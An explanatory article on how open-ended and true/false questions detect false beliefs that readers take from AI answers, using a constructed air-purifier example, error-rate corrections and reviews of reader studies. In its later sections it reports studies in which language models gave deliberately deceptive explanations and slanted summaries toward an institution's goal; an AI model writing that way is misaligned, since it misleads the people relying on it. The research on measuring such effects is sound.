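# Open-ended and closed-ended questions for detecting false beliefs left by AI answers

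## Two ways to ask what a reader now believes

People who ask AI systems such as chatbots practical questions sometimes come away with false beliefs. This can happen even when every sentence in the answer is true, because readers fill in what a text leaves out. Researchers can look for these beliefs with two basic types of question. An open-ended question, such as "What did you learn from this answer?", lets readers reply in their own words. A closed-ended item gives them a statement or question with fixed response options, such as true, false or don't know. The two types can lead researchers to quite different conclusions about what the same reader believes.

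### The air purifier answer

A constructed example makes the difference easier to see. There is no real user or product behind it. Someone with asthma asks an AI system whether a certain air purifier would help, and gets this reply:

> Fine particles in the air can trigger asthma attacks. In a trial, this purifier removed 80% of fine particles.

Both sentences are true. But the trial took place in a sealed chamber, and the testers never measured asthma. Suppose also that the purifier removes only about half of the fine particles in an ordinary home, and that doctors do not recommend it. A reader could then form at least these false beliefs:

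- the trial showed fewer asthma attacks;
- an ordinary home would see the same 80% reduction;
- doctors recommend the purifier.

Each of them is an implied claim, something the answer does not state but readers may infer from it. The wording supports some of these inferences more than others. A sentence about asthma attacks comes right before a sentence about a trial, so it is natural to connect the two, and the word "trial" does not suggest a sealed chamber. The belief about doctors has the least support. A reader might infer it by assuming that an AI system would not answer a medical question with a device that doctors had not approved.

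The example has to stipulate that the 80% figure fails in ordinary homes, because results for real purifiers vary. Lu, Laumbach and colleagues (2023) note in *Real-World Effectiveness of Portable Air Cleaners in Reducing Home Particulate Matter Concentrations* that advertised performance usually comes from chamber studies. Earlier experiments had typically found 50–60% less fine particulate matter indoors, with a range of 23% to 92%. In their own measurements in New Jersey homes, the average level fell by 78.8% in the room with the purifier and by 57.9% in a second room. A more recent study of 19 homes around Boston, *Portable HEPA air filtration effects on particulate matter, radioactivity, and chemical constituents*, found a reduction of about 60%. With a purifier like the one in New Jersey, "your home would see the same 80%" would be nearly right about the room with the purifier and wrong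 about the second room. A researcher can count agreement with a statement as a false belief only after someone has established that the statement is false.

Test statements about asthma need the same care. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answers "Possibly" to the question of whether air cleaners can reduce allergy or asthma symptoms. Its *Guide to Air Cleaners in the Home* adds that studies have found improvements in one or more symptoms, but not in all of them and not always large ones. *Health Benefits of Air Purification* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review whose affiliations include the company Amway (China), lists many real trials that measured asthma, with mixed results. For example, a trial with 43 asthmatic children found better asthma control, while another with 126 children found no significant change in days with symptoms. So "this purifier helps with asthma"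 would make a poor test statement, since nobody could say with confidence that it is false. "The trial showed fewer asthma attacks" is much better, because it can be checked against the trial report.

### The same reader under each question

A take-away question is an open-ended question about the main message or conclusion the reader drew. For example, a reader might believe that the trial counted asthma attacks and found fewer of them. A researcher asks her, "What is the main thing you took away from this answer?", and she writes, "it's good for asthma". The researcher then shows her the item "The trial found that people who used the purifier had fewer asthma attacks", and she chooses "true".

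The item recorded her false belief, but her reply to the take-away question is much less clear. She may have meant that a trial proved it, but someone who merely thinks that cleaner air ought to help, which is close to the EPA's own position, could have given the same four-word reply. So could someone who thinks doctors recommend the product. Whoever sorts the replies has to choose one of these readings or file the reply as unclear.

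The table sets this reader beside three others, all of them constructed.

| What the reader believes | Reply to the take-away question | Response to the item about fewer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The trial counted attacks and found fewer | "It's good for asthma" | True |
| The trial counted attacks and found fewer | "It removed 80% of fine particles in a trial" | True |
| Cleaner air probably helps; no view on what the trial measured | "It's good for asthma" | Don't know, or "true" as a guess |
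| Doctors recommend the purifier; no view on what the trial measured | "It's good for asthma" | Don't know, or "true" as a guess |

The second reader is just as wrong as the first, but her written reply is true because it only repeats the number in the answer's second sentence and leaves out her false belief. The closed-ended item detects that belief. It may also record a false belief for the third reader, who had no opinion about the trial until the researcher asked him about it. It doesn't show what the fourth reader believes about doctors, because nobody wrote an item about doctors. Researchers can estimate an error rate for each of these failures, and the choice of question depends heavily on those rates.

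With either kind of question, some people who report the false belief will have held it before they saw the answer. Researchers therefore use a control group of comparable people who get the same questions but see either no answer or a version without the suspect wording. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, gives an example from a lawsuit over advertising. If 40% of the people who saw the disputed advertisement were confused, but so were 20% of those who saw a control advertisement, only the difference of 20 percentage points counts against the disputed one. With the same figures for the purifier, a researcher without a control group would attribute to the answer twice as many false beliefs as it caused.

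The choice of control also determines what the difference between the groups measures. If the control group sees no answer, the difference measures the effect of the whole answer. To measure the effect of a particular wording, the control group can see the same answer with "in a trial" replaced by "in a sealed-chamber test that did not measure asthma". This second comparison is probably more useful for someone who wants to fix the answer.

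According to the National Academies manual, volunteers from an online panel are generally good enough for comparing randomly assigned groups, but a precise estimate of how common a belief is among all readers requires a better sample. The exception is when a trait changes how people react. People with asthma may well read the purifier answer differently from people without it, so a panel with few asthmatics could give the wrong difference for the readers who matter most.

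### Why checking the sentences does not find these beliefs

Checking only the text of an answer would take less work than questioning readers, but it can miss false beliefs the answer leaves them with. Much automated fact-checking of AI answers splits an answer into small claims and compares each with a trusted source. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for scoring long answers, includes a prompt that has a language model do the splitting. The prompt says no claim may contain information "beyond what is explicitly stated" in the paragraph. This rule is sensible, since the model could otherwise add claims of its own that would count against the answer. But under this rule, the purifier answer yields only two claims, one about particles as a trigger and one about the 80%. Both are true, so the answer gets a perfect score and the belief about fewer attacks is never checked.

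Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that better sources or stricter logic would not close this gap. They call a text misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported, and they count as implied whatever human readers would typically infer. One of their examples is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers infer that the fight came first, and often that it caused the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence would be misleading even though it is literally compatible with the facts.

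Their other examples concern systems that accept a claim when it follows logically from known facts. Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Then "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%" follows, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But people who hear this sentence tend to conclude that other countries might face an increase, which the known fact doesn't support. Chan and colleagues base their argument on earlier work in linguistics and psychology, not on a new test of readers. They argue convincingly that human inference differs from logic, but they don't estimate how many readers any particular sentence would mislead.

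The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) treats this as a real limit on such methods and extends it to the splitting step, since breaking up a text can preserve its truth but lose what it implied. The objection has less force for purely arithmetical claims. The survey cites a system for checking financial claims that accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Sentence checks are good at finding false sentences, but the purifier answer doesn't contain any.

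Advertising regulators faced the same difficulty decades ago. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) commits the agency to judging "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". In one of the cases behind that policy, the label on Listerine mouthwash put the line "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line recommending the product for colds and sore throats, among other things. The Commission concluded that together the two lines conveyed a third message, that Listerine can cure or prevent colds because it kills germs. The purifier answer has much the same structure, with particles in place of germs.

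*In the Matter of Honeywell Inc* (1998), an FTC complaint, is a real case about air purifiers. It challenged advertisements built around a filter that removes 99.97% of particles. That figure referred to particles that pass through the filter. How much cleaner the air in a home gets also depends on how much air the machine processes and how fast new pollutants arrive. The FTC alleged that the advertisements conveyed, expressly or by implication, a 99.97% reduction in the air people breathe at home. The parallel is imperfect because one advertisement also explicitly promised "proven relief of allergy symptoms", which a check of individual sentences could have caught.

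Language models can produce this kind of text without any instruction to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 invented scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts about something a person had to decide on. Each configuration summarised the facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in a health plan. The goal hardly changed which facts appeared. Neutral summaries included 99.6% of the adverse facts, and summaries written with a goal included 98.5%. But with a goal, all 12 configurations shifted their wording towards it and put favourable facts earlier on average, 11 of them by a statistically significant amount. One summary described a yearly maximum of $8,900 in costs as "just $8,900".

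To see whether such shifts matter to people, Giannouris and colleagues had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries. The annotators picked the goal-driven summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments on the pairs with the largest measured shifts, and in 14% on the pairs with the smallest. However, they could see all six facts, while an ordinary reader sees only the answer and may not notice that anything is missing. The study is good evidence that models write summaries that an informed person finds slanted, but it did not test what an uninformed person believes after reading them.

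An expert who knows the facts can often guess what a reader believes after reading a text. The FTC identifies many implied claims from the advertisement alone, and asks for outside evidence, such as surveys, when the text does not settle the matter. In one such case, a complaint alleged that buyers would wrongly assume an Alaskan seller's unmarked craft products were handmade by Alaska natives. The Commission dismissed it because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this. Not every misunderstanding counts against the text. Its policy statement quotes an older decision on the few people who may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Telling a significant minority from a handful of confused people requires asking readers what they believe and counting how many were misled.

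### Which question, and about which claims

An open-ended question about what readers took away from an answer does not suggest beliefs to them, but the results depend on what they mention and how clearly they express it. True/false items are easy to count and can detect beliefs that readers would not mention on their own, though some people will agree with statements they did not already believe. Researchers can also use both, as advertising researchers do when they start with general questions, move to specific ones, and include statements that the advertisement does not imply.

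Choosing which claims to test may be the harder problem. A researcher who has read the purifier's trial report will quickly think of the sealed chamber and the missing asthma data, and will write items about both. Nothing in the report would prompt an item about doctors. Some readers may even have inferred that the purifier can replace an inhaler. If no item covers a belief, the true/false results will be the same whether no reader holds it or half of them do. Nobody knows in advance what readers inferred, so the list can't come only from the researcher's own reading of the answer.

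## What each kind of question misses and overcounts

Suppose 10% of readers write that the purifier trial found fewer asthma attacks, while 54% of similar readers call the same statement true. Both results could occur if 40% of readers believe it, depending on how often believers give each reply and how often other readers give the same reply without believing it.

### Three error rates

Let b be the share of readers who believe a particular false claim after they read an answer. Only some of them will bring it up. The mention probability, r, is the chance that a reader who holds the belief states it in reply to an open-ended question. If nobody states the claim without believing it, then

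share who mention the claim = rb

A closed-ended item can go wrong in two directions. Some believers don't agree with it, perhaps because they misread it or don't recognise their own belief in the researcher's wording. The detection probability, s, is the chance that a believer does agree. The false agreement rate, g, is the chance that someone without the belief agrees anyway, for example by guessing or because the item suggested the idea. Believers make up a share b of the readers and everyone else makes up 1 − b, so

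share who agree with the item = sb + g(1 − b)

This example uses illustrative values of r = 0.25, s = 0.9 and g = 0.3, and assumes that 40% of readers believe the claim after seeing the answer, against 10% of a control group. Out of 1,000 people who saw the answer, 400 believe the claim. Of these, 100 mention it and 360 agree with the item. Another 180 people agree without believing the claim, so 540 agree in total. Out of 1,000 people in the control group, 100 believe the claim. Of these, 25 mention it and 90 agree with the item. Another 270 people agree without believing the claim.

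| | Saw the answer | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the claim | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Mention it | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 points |
| Agree with the item | 54% | 36% | 18 points |

The open-ended question misses three quarters of the believers in both groups, so the difference shrinks to a quarter of its true size. The item's agreement rate overstates how many readers believe the claim (54% instead of 40%), but the difference in agreement understates how many of them the answer misled (18 points instead of 30). The control group contains more people without the belief and therefore more false agreement (270 against 180), so subtracting its agreement rate takes away too much. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the difference in agreement is s − g times the true difference, here 0.6 × 30. Since s − g can't be more than 1, the raw difference is then a lower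 bound on the true one, apart from chance variation.

The 7.5-point difference in mentions is statistically almost as strong as the 18-point difference in agreement. Chance variation is smaller when nearly everyone gives the same reply, and almost nobody in the control group mentions the claim. With 400 people per group, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 1.7 points for the difference in mentions and 3.5 points for the difference in agreement, so the differences are about 4.4 and 5.2 times their standard errors. A researcher who only wants to know whether the AI answer spreads the belief at all could use either question.

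### Working back to the true share

If a researcher knows s and g, the second equation gives b:

b = (agreement − g) / (s − g)

For the readers who saw the answer, this is (54 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 40%. For the control group, it is (36 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 10%.

The formula comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave this formula to correct it. In medical terms, s is the test's sensitivity and 1 − g is its specificity.

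The correction can be large even for a good test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detects about 94% of infections and wrongly flags about 3% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, because even a small false positive rate produces a large share of the positive results when almost everyone is uninfected. The same would happen with a false belief that few readers hold. The corrected HIV estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from one error among 32 uninfected people.

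Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, used the formula to correct the scores language models give when grading other models' answers. One of their illustrations has the same error rates as the example above. At those rates, the raw score is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. So if 90% of readers believed a claim, only 84% would agree with the item.

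Some results show that the error rates must be wrong. With g = 0.3, for example, an agreement rate of 25% would mean that a negative share of readers believed the claim. Edwards and colleagues explain that this can happen when the error rates come from people unlike those in the study. If s equals g, believers and non-believers agree equally often, so the agreement rate can't be used to estimate b.

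The bigger obstacle for studies of readers is that they have no reference test for what a reader believes. Epidemiologists, by contrast, can check a rapid test against a laboratory test, and Lee and colleagues check the grading model against human graders. Researchers can estimate g with control items, which are plausible statements that the answer does not imply. This works if few people already believe the control items and they are about as tempting as the real ones. Estimating s is harder because it requires a group of people who are known to hold the belief.

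Even so, a researcher can work out a range. In the example, 36% of the control group agreed, so g can't be above 36%, or the formula would give a negative share of believers. If s is 0.9, the true difference is between 20 and 33 points for any g from 0 to 36%. The share of believers after the answer has a wider range, from 33% to 60%.

### When subtracting the control group fails

These calculations assume that r, s and g are the same in both groups. An answer can change them without changing what anyone believes.

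Suppose 40% of people already think that doctors recommend air purifiers. The answer does not affect this belief, but it gets readers thinking about purifiers and asthma, so r rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and mentions rise from 4% to 10%. Subtracting the control group's rate gives an apparent effect of 6 points, even though the answer misled nobody. In the earlier example, an answer that misled 30% of its readers produced a difference of only 7.5 points.

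An answer can also raise g by making a topic familiar. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, cite experiments in which people found repeated statements easier to process and judged them truer than new ones. They worry that response options which repeat misinformation could trigger this sense of familiarity. An item about a "trial" and "asthma" repeats words that only the group shown the answer has just read. If 10% of both groups believe the claim but g is 0.4 among readers of the answer and 0.3 in the control group, agreement is 45% and 36%, a difference of 9 points with no difference in belief. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with g = 0.3 for both groups increases this false difference to 15 points.

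The error can even reverse the direction of the result. Readers of the answer may feel better informed and guess less, so their g might fall to 0.15. If the answer also doubles the share of believers from 10% to 20%, agreement still drops from 36% to 30%. Correcting with g = 0.3 for both groups then implies that the answer reduced the belief by 10 points, when the belief rose by 10 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data on grading by language models. The study compared how accurately two models answered a set of biology questions. Both grading models were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. For one grader, s − g was 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models gave a negative difference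 with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. The same arithmetic applies to readers of an AI answer, although they are a different case from grading models.

Edwards and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the error rates separately in each group, which for closed-ended items means asking both groups the control items. A control group that sees the same answer without the suspect wording has also just read about purifiers, trials and asthma, so its r and g are probably closer to the other readers' than those of a group that sees no answer. Control items can't be used to estimate r, so a no-answer control group is especially risky with open-ended questions.

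### Why readers leave beliefs out

A reader may fail to mention a belief because it does not come to mind. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966), 929 high-school students listened to lists of words. Before each word or group of words, they heard the name of its category, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". Half then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half saw the category names next to the lines. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by an average of 19.8 words, or 126%. On nearly every list, students who had started without the names remembered more words when they got them in a second test, which shows that many of the missing words had been in memory all along.

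The category names also led students to make errors. On a 24-word list where the names helped much less, students who saw them wrote an average of 1.7 more correct words, but also 1.4 more words that fit the categories and were not on the list. A closed-ended item states the whole belief, which makes it a much stronger cue than a category name. It should therefore find more beliefs than an open-ended question, which Connor Desai and Reimers compare to a memory test with few cues.

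Recall also varies from one moment to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people tried to recall the same list three times in a row, and they recalled only about half of the words on all three attempts. r is a probability because the same reader might mention a belief on one occasion and leave it out on another.

But those students were trying to write down everything they could, whereas someone who answers "What did you learn from this answer?" also has to decide what is worth saying. A reader who takes it for granted that the trial counted asthma attacks may see no reason to mention it. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested whether open-ended survey answers reflect the concerns that matter to people, and found that on balance they do. That finding is more reassuring for a pollster who wants to know what people care about than for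 a researcher looking for false beliefs, since a reader can hold a false belief without caring much about it.

People also hold things back to avoid being wrong. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) notes that even when a memory test has no rule about guessing, people may assume that the experimenter wants accuracy as well as quantity. When encouraged to be less inhibited, people report more words, but most of the additional ones are errors. If this carries over to readers of AI answers, pressing them to write more would uncover fewer real beliefs than the longer replies suggest. People can also avoid errors by giving vaguer answers (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014). For example, "It's good for asthma" is harder to get wrong than a statement about what the trial measured.

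### Being free not to answer

Open-ended questions usually differ from closed-ended ones in that people have to answer in their own words and can leave out whatever they are unsure about. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994), in *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, tested these two differences separately. They gave 89 psychology students 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who composed the "Moonlight Sonata". Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. In each format, some had to answer every question, even if they had to guess, and the rest could skip questions. Students earned money for correct answers and lost some of it for wrong ones.

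| | Correct, as a share of all questions | Correct, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Own words, could skip | 47.8% | 76.6% |
| Own words, had to answer | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Five options, could skip | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Five options, had to answer | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The table suggests that the freedom to skip questions, rather than the open-ended format, makes answers more reliable. Researchers had usually compared people who wrote their own answers and could skip with people who chose from options and had to answer. In that comparison, the first group gives fewer correct answers but more reliable ones (76.6% against 67.0%). But students who chose from options were just as reliable when they could skip, and they still got more questions right than those who wrote their own answers. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern when they tested memory for a list of words.

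For true/false items, this is a strong argument for a "don't know" option, which should lower g by giving unsure readers an alternative to guessing. It will probably lower s a little too. When the students who had chosen from options went back to the questions they had skipped, they got 31.1% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so they had held back some real knowledge. In a further experiment, students lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. Those who chose from options were then right in 92.7% of the answers they gave, but their correct answers fell from 61.5% to 46.4% of all questions. So r and s depend partly on how serious a mistake seems, and values from one study may not hold in another.

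A "don't know" option mainly filters out people with no real opinion. Readers who are sure of a false claim have no reason to choose it. The comparison with general knowledge is therefore limited, since a student who skips a question usually avoids a mistake.

It also doesn't remove every source of false agreement. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Myths in psychology*, a study of misconceptions among Spanish psychology students, lists this among the limitations of the true/false format. Unbalanced response options can make the problem worse. Sutton and Douglas (2020), in *Agreeing to disagree*, discuss a survey in which 45% of British participants seemed to agree that Covid-19 was a Chinese bioweapon. The survey had four options for agreeing, from "a little" to "completely", and only one for not agreeing.

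### How complete the list has to be

So far the researcher has had one particular claim in mind. Now consider all the false beliefs that readers took away from an answer, counting each belief once for every reader who holds it. Coverage, c, is the share of them that the researcher's list of items includes. The items catch a share cs of all the false beliefs, while an open-ended question catches a share r. The list therefore catches more if

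c > r / s

With r = 0.25 and s = 0.9, the threshold is about 28%. If readers hold 1,000 false beliefs in total, the open-ended question finds 250. A list that covers half of the beliefs finds 450, but one that covers a fifth finds only 180. Asking the open-ended question along with the list that covers half would find about 590, if readers who don't mention a belief are no more likely than others to miss the item about it.

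A threshold of 28% may be harder to meet than it seems, even though one widespread misunderstanding counts many times, because a list can leave out a lot even on a familiar subject. When Pew Research Center asked people an open-ended question about political issues, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list in the closed-ended version.

The threshold also makes the list look better than it is, because it counts the beliefs that the items catch and ignores false agreement. In the first example, a third of the people who agreed with the item did not believe the claim. The open-ended question had no such errors only because, under the model's assumptions, nobody mentions a claim without believing it and nobody misreads a reply when sorting. The model also uses the same s for every item.

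The most doubtful assumption is that r is the same for every claim. Suppose half of the false beliefs have an r of 0.45 and the other half, which readers take for granted, have an r of 0.05. The average is still 0.25 and the overall threshold is still 28%. But to catch more than the open-ended question does, a list has to cover half of the beliefs that readers mention easily and only about 6% of the ones they take for granted.

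Differences in r can also put claims in the wrong order. If 60% of readers believe a claim with an r of 0.05, 3% will mention it. If 20% believe another claim with an r of 0.45, 9% will mention it. A researcher who ranked the claims by number of mentions would put the less common belief first, and might never write an item about the one most readers hold.

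## How studies of AI answers have tested readers

Studies of AI answers have used both types of question. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 relied on closed-ended questions. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had people rate news headlines before and after an AI system called each one true or false. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of an AI system's answers. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) validated a dataset called FrameRef by having people judge short claims that a language model had reworded.

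Two other experiments let people answer in their own words. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked people to name possible medical conditions after using a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic from a language model or a web search and then write advice about it.

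| Study | People | Question | Who chose the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | 589 in the US, 20 headlines each | How true or false each headline seemed, on a slider from 1 to 5 | The researchers |
| Wu and colleagues | 304 in the US, 24 claims or opinions each | Belief on a slider from 0% to 100%, then a choice of two options for the AI's position | The researchers, from two existing datasets |
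| De Lima and colleagues | 120, 20 claims each | Whether the claim is accurate, yes or no | The researchers, from two fact-checking datasets |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 in the UK, up to two cases each | "Please name all specific medical conditions you consider relevant to your decision" | The participants, but doctors listed the correct conditions |
| Melumad and Yun | 10,462 in seven experiments | Advice for a friend, in their own words | The participants |

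Some of these studies used old AI systems. Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, and Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current systems may well mislead people more or less often, but the questions used to test readers would have the same strengths and gaps.

### Claims chosen before the answer existed

In the three closed-ended experiments, the researchers chose the claims before producing the AI text. Danry and colleagues started with 40 headlines and had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each one. They ended up with 28 headlines that each had one honest and one deceptive explanation. Someone testing a real AI answer has to start with the finished text and work out which claims readers may have inferred from it.

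Fixing the claim in advance makes it easier to measure an effect. In one study, about half of the participants saw only the AI system's verdict, and the others also saw an explanation. A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a 1-to-5 scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict.

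Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. They measured the size of the change regardless of direction, so the result may partly reflect how far each rating could move. Someone who rates a true headline at 4.5 can raise it by only half a point after an honest explanation but lower it by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

The participants rated only the headlines. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, a US organisation that provides abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". According to the deceptive explanation, the organisation was about to launch a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A participant could reject the headline but believe the claim about the bus tour. If the tour was also invented, the AI system would have misled this person, but the data would not show it.

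*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also covers trivia statements. One example is "The black box in a plane is black", which the researchers list as true. They list the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so a participant who learned the truth would count as misled. The results above come from the headlines and don't depend on this item. However, the researchers who checked the explanations missed the mistake, even though they worked independently and had been instructed by a professional fact-checker.

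### Asking before and after

Danry et al. and Wu et al. asked each person about the same claim before and after the AI's response, rather than comparing readers with a control group that saw no answer. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will probably do so both times, so the tendency mostly cancels out when the two answers are compared. Asking twice also accounts for what each person believed beforehand.

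The disadvantage of asking the question before people read the answer is that they learn what to look for. Someone who has just judged whether the purifier trial counted asthma attacks will read the word "trial" with that question in mind, and may notice that the answer never mentions a count. A reader who had not seen the question might miss this. For implied claims, a before-and-after design could therefore prevent the misunderstanding that the researcher wants to measure.

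People could also see their first rating when they gave the second. Danry and colleagues started the slider at the first rating, and Wu and colleagues marked the first rating on the scale. Seeing the earlier rating makes it easy to leave it unchanged, or to move it a little in the direction the AI seems to recommend. It is hard to tell which tendency is stronger. A separate control group avoids both problems, but needs more people to measure a change of the same size.

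### Wrong conclusions from correct answers

Of the three closed-ended experiments, Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing what people wrongly conclude from a true answer. In half the trials, participants judged a factual claim, read an AI answer to a related question, and judged the claim again. For instance, the answer to a question about where the 2016 Summer Olympics were held was "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", with an encyclopedia as the source. Participants had to work out what the answer meant for the claim.

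The AI's answers to these factual questions were always correct and gave enough information to settle the claims. On average, participants were right about 63.3% of the claims before they read the answer and 80.0% afterwards, so they were still wrong about one claim in five.

The other trials used opinions from an online discussion forum, and the AI argued for or against them. In both kinds of trial, people also had to choose whether the AI's position was "true" or "false" for a factual claim, or "agree" or "disagree" for an opinion. They chose wrongly in 712 cases, or 9.8%. In 75% of these cases, their belief moved away from the AI's actual position, compared with 13% of the cases where they chose correctly.

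Neither more detail nor a more confident tone clearly changed how often people misread the AI, but both affected how much it persuaded them. On the 100-point slider, readers' beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after very confident ones.

For the factual claims, people misread about 10% of the answers and misjudged about 20% of the claims, so misreadings can explain at most about half of the wrong final judgments. In the remaining cases, people correctly reported or guessed what the AI's answer meant for the claim but still judged the claim wrongly. Some of them probably didn't believe the AI. A researcher who saw only the final judgments could not tell disbelief from misunderstanding.

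The 9.8% is an uncertain measure of misunderstanding. With two options, someone who doesn't know the AI's position will still choose correctly half the time. If every wrong choice was a guess, people were guessing in about 20% of cases. But some wrong choices may be slips or come from people who gave their own opinion instead of the AI's. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and these people may have misread more answers than most. Even if they misread half of the answers, including them would raise the rate only to about 11%.

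Someone who understood the AI's position but inferred something extra would pass this check. Researchers could adapt it to implied claims by adding a third option. Readers of the purifier answer would see the statement "The trial counted asthma attacks" and choose whether the answer states it, contradicts it or does neither. Anyone who chose the first option would have mistaken an inference for something they had read. Researchers would still need a separate item about belief, because a reader can believe a claim while knowing that the answer doesn't contain it.

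### Judging claims without an answer

Participants in De Lima and colleagues' experiment read single claims rather than AI answers, and judged from memory whether each claim was accurate. There were 40 claims in six wordings: the original, and five that a language model had written to sound authoritative, widely accepted, emotional, sensational or prestigious. People accepted the claim in 1,505 of 2,400 judgments, although only half were about true claims. They accepted true claims 70% of the time and false ones 55%.

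The format probably explains part of this, because it had no "don't know" option. When people said they knew little about the topic, they accepted 52% of the false claims in their original wording, about the rate expected from guessing. When they said they knew the topic well, they accepted 66%. Danry and colleagues similarly found that after a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines more. In both experiments, people rated their knowledge after judging the claim, so some may have felt knowledgeable because they had just accepted it. Either way, a "don't know" option would probably have filtered out few of these confident errors.

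The 55% includes both false beliefs that people already had and false agreement, and none of it can be attributed to an AI answer. It gives a sense of how high agreement with false statements can be before people have read anything.

De Lima and colleagues tested whether the wording of a claim affects whether people accept it. Acceptance of false claims varied with the wording, and chance alone would produce variation at least that large only about 4% of the time. Acceptance of true claims did not clearly vary. The test treats the judgments as independent, although each person made 20 of them, so the 4% figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

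Some of the new wordings also implied claims of their own. One version of a sentence about the birthplace of the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan began "According to a widely recognized authority on historical figures". De Lima and colleagues had told the language model to credit a generic expert without naming one, so the sentence referred to no particular authority. A reader could correctly accept that Vaughan was born in Dallas and falsely believe that an expert had confirmed it, but the yes/no question would record only the correct belief.

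### Medical conditions named after a chat

Bean and colleagues gave people descriptions of medical cases to imagine as their own. Some used one of three chatbots for help, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Everyone then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named, in their own words, the medical conditions they based that choice on.

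When the researchers gave the cases directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used the chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The groups did not clearly differ in their choice of care. Overall, 43% of people chose the right level.

Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could compare what people had read with what they wrote. Each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of its conversations. In at least 47% of those conversations, the condition was on the screen but not in the person's reply.

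Bean and colleagues see this as a failure of communication between chatbot and user. A low mention probability could produce the same gap, if people took the right condition seriously but did not write it down. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, although the question asked for all the relevant ones. Their choices of care partly test this explanation. If chatbot users had recognised the right condition without writing it down, they should have chosen the right care more often than the control group, but they didn't. This check is weak, because the control group named more relevant conditions and didn't choose better care either. Asking people directly about each condition the chatbot had raised would have been more informative, though it would also have reminded them of conditions they had dismissed or forgotten.

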